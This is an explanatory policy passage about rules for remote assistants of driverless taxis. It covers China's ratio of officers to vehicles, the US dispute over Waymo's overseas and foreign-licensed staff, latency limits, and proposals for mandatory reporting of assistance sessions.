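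In 2023, trial guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport allowed fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety officers, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. Under such a rule, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70.

A ratio of one officer to three vehicles makes sense if officers must watch their vehicles continuously. If they only answer requests, it could leave them with almost nothing to do. If each vehicle needed a minute of help every two hours, as in the earlier example, three vehicles would occupy an officer for 2.5 per cent of her time. She would probably struggle to stay alert, and a local emergency could still affect all three vehicles at once.

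### The American dispute over licences and location

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that people who influence a vehicle's behaviour on American roads should generally hold an American driving licence. About half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local licence instead. The office distinguishes this from the situation at Motional, where a few assistants lack an American licence only because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.

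The companies reply that their assistants advise the ADS and do not drive. This is a good argument against applying every requirement for drivers to assistants, because an assistant does not need to be able to park a car or brake smoothly. But she may have to decide whether a manoeuvre is lawful, and for that she needs to know the local traffic rules.

A licence is an imprecise test of that knowledge. Traffic laws differ somewhat between American states, so an assistant licensed in Michigan may not have learned the rules in Texas. She may also have passed her test 20 years ago. The licence also does not show that she can interpret a street through several cameras. A test on the rules of each city she serves, with video of unusual scenes, would be more relevant, and would not exclude people whose disability affects their driving but not their judgement of a scene.

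California's wording appears to allow Waymo's arrangement because it does not specify where an assistant's licence must be issued, although the company must record the place of issue. The state's requirement to certify people for each type of request could cover local traffic law, but only if the DMV requires the assessments to include it.

No published case shows that a foreign licence caused a mistake. The assistant in the Austin school bus case worked in Michigan, and someone who knows the law could still misread a bus's signals. The lack of such a case does not prove that foreign-licensed staff are as accurate as US-licensed staff. Waymo already checks its agents' answers, so it could provide evidence by comparing the error rates of its American and Philippine centres on the same types of request.

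Markey's office also objects to overseas centres because foreign laws may govern their security and data protection. This concern does not depend on the assistants' skill. The report gives no example of a breach at such a centre, but regulators need not wait for one before requiring secure connections and limits on access. Requiring assistants to work in the United States would place them under American law, but a poorly secured American centre would still be vulnerable to attack.

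### Latency and reporting

A federal limit on latency would have a clearer purpose for remote driving than for remote assistance, where the network causes only a small part of the delay. A limit on how old an image can be when the assistant relies on it to give approval would also cover the time the assistant spends studying the scene.

Markey's office asks for evidence-based measures of latency but does not propose a specific limit. It also argues that requirements should be stricter for vehicles without a safety driver. That distinction is reasonable, because a safety driver can notice when a remote assistant's answer is out of date and intervene.

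The case for mandatory reporting is stronger, although reporting would not itself prevent mistakes. Without data on sessions and their results, regulators cannot tell whether wrong answers come from unclear prompts, poor pictures, fatigue or ignorance of the law. Companies object that they count interventions differently, which is a reason to adopt a common definition rather than to keep the data secret. Their concern about commercial confidentiality could justify sending some data only to regulators, as Germany does.

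A useful report would separate requests the vehicle resolved itself from those in which a person's answer changed its plan. It would also include the longest waits, the answers reviewers later judged wrong, and whether the vehicle followed those answers. Reporting only the total number of requests could discourage companies from programming their vehicles to ask for help when unsure.

Markey's investigation had not led to a federal requirement when his office published its findings. The report calls on policymakers to set clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further, but it does not name a bill or propose wording for one. It is more specific in its demands about assistants' licences and location than about how the government would measure their performance.
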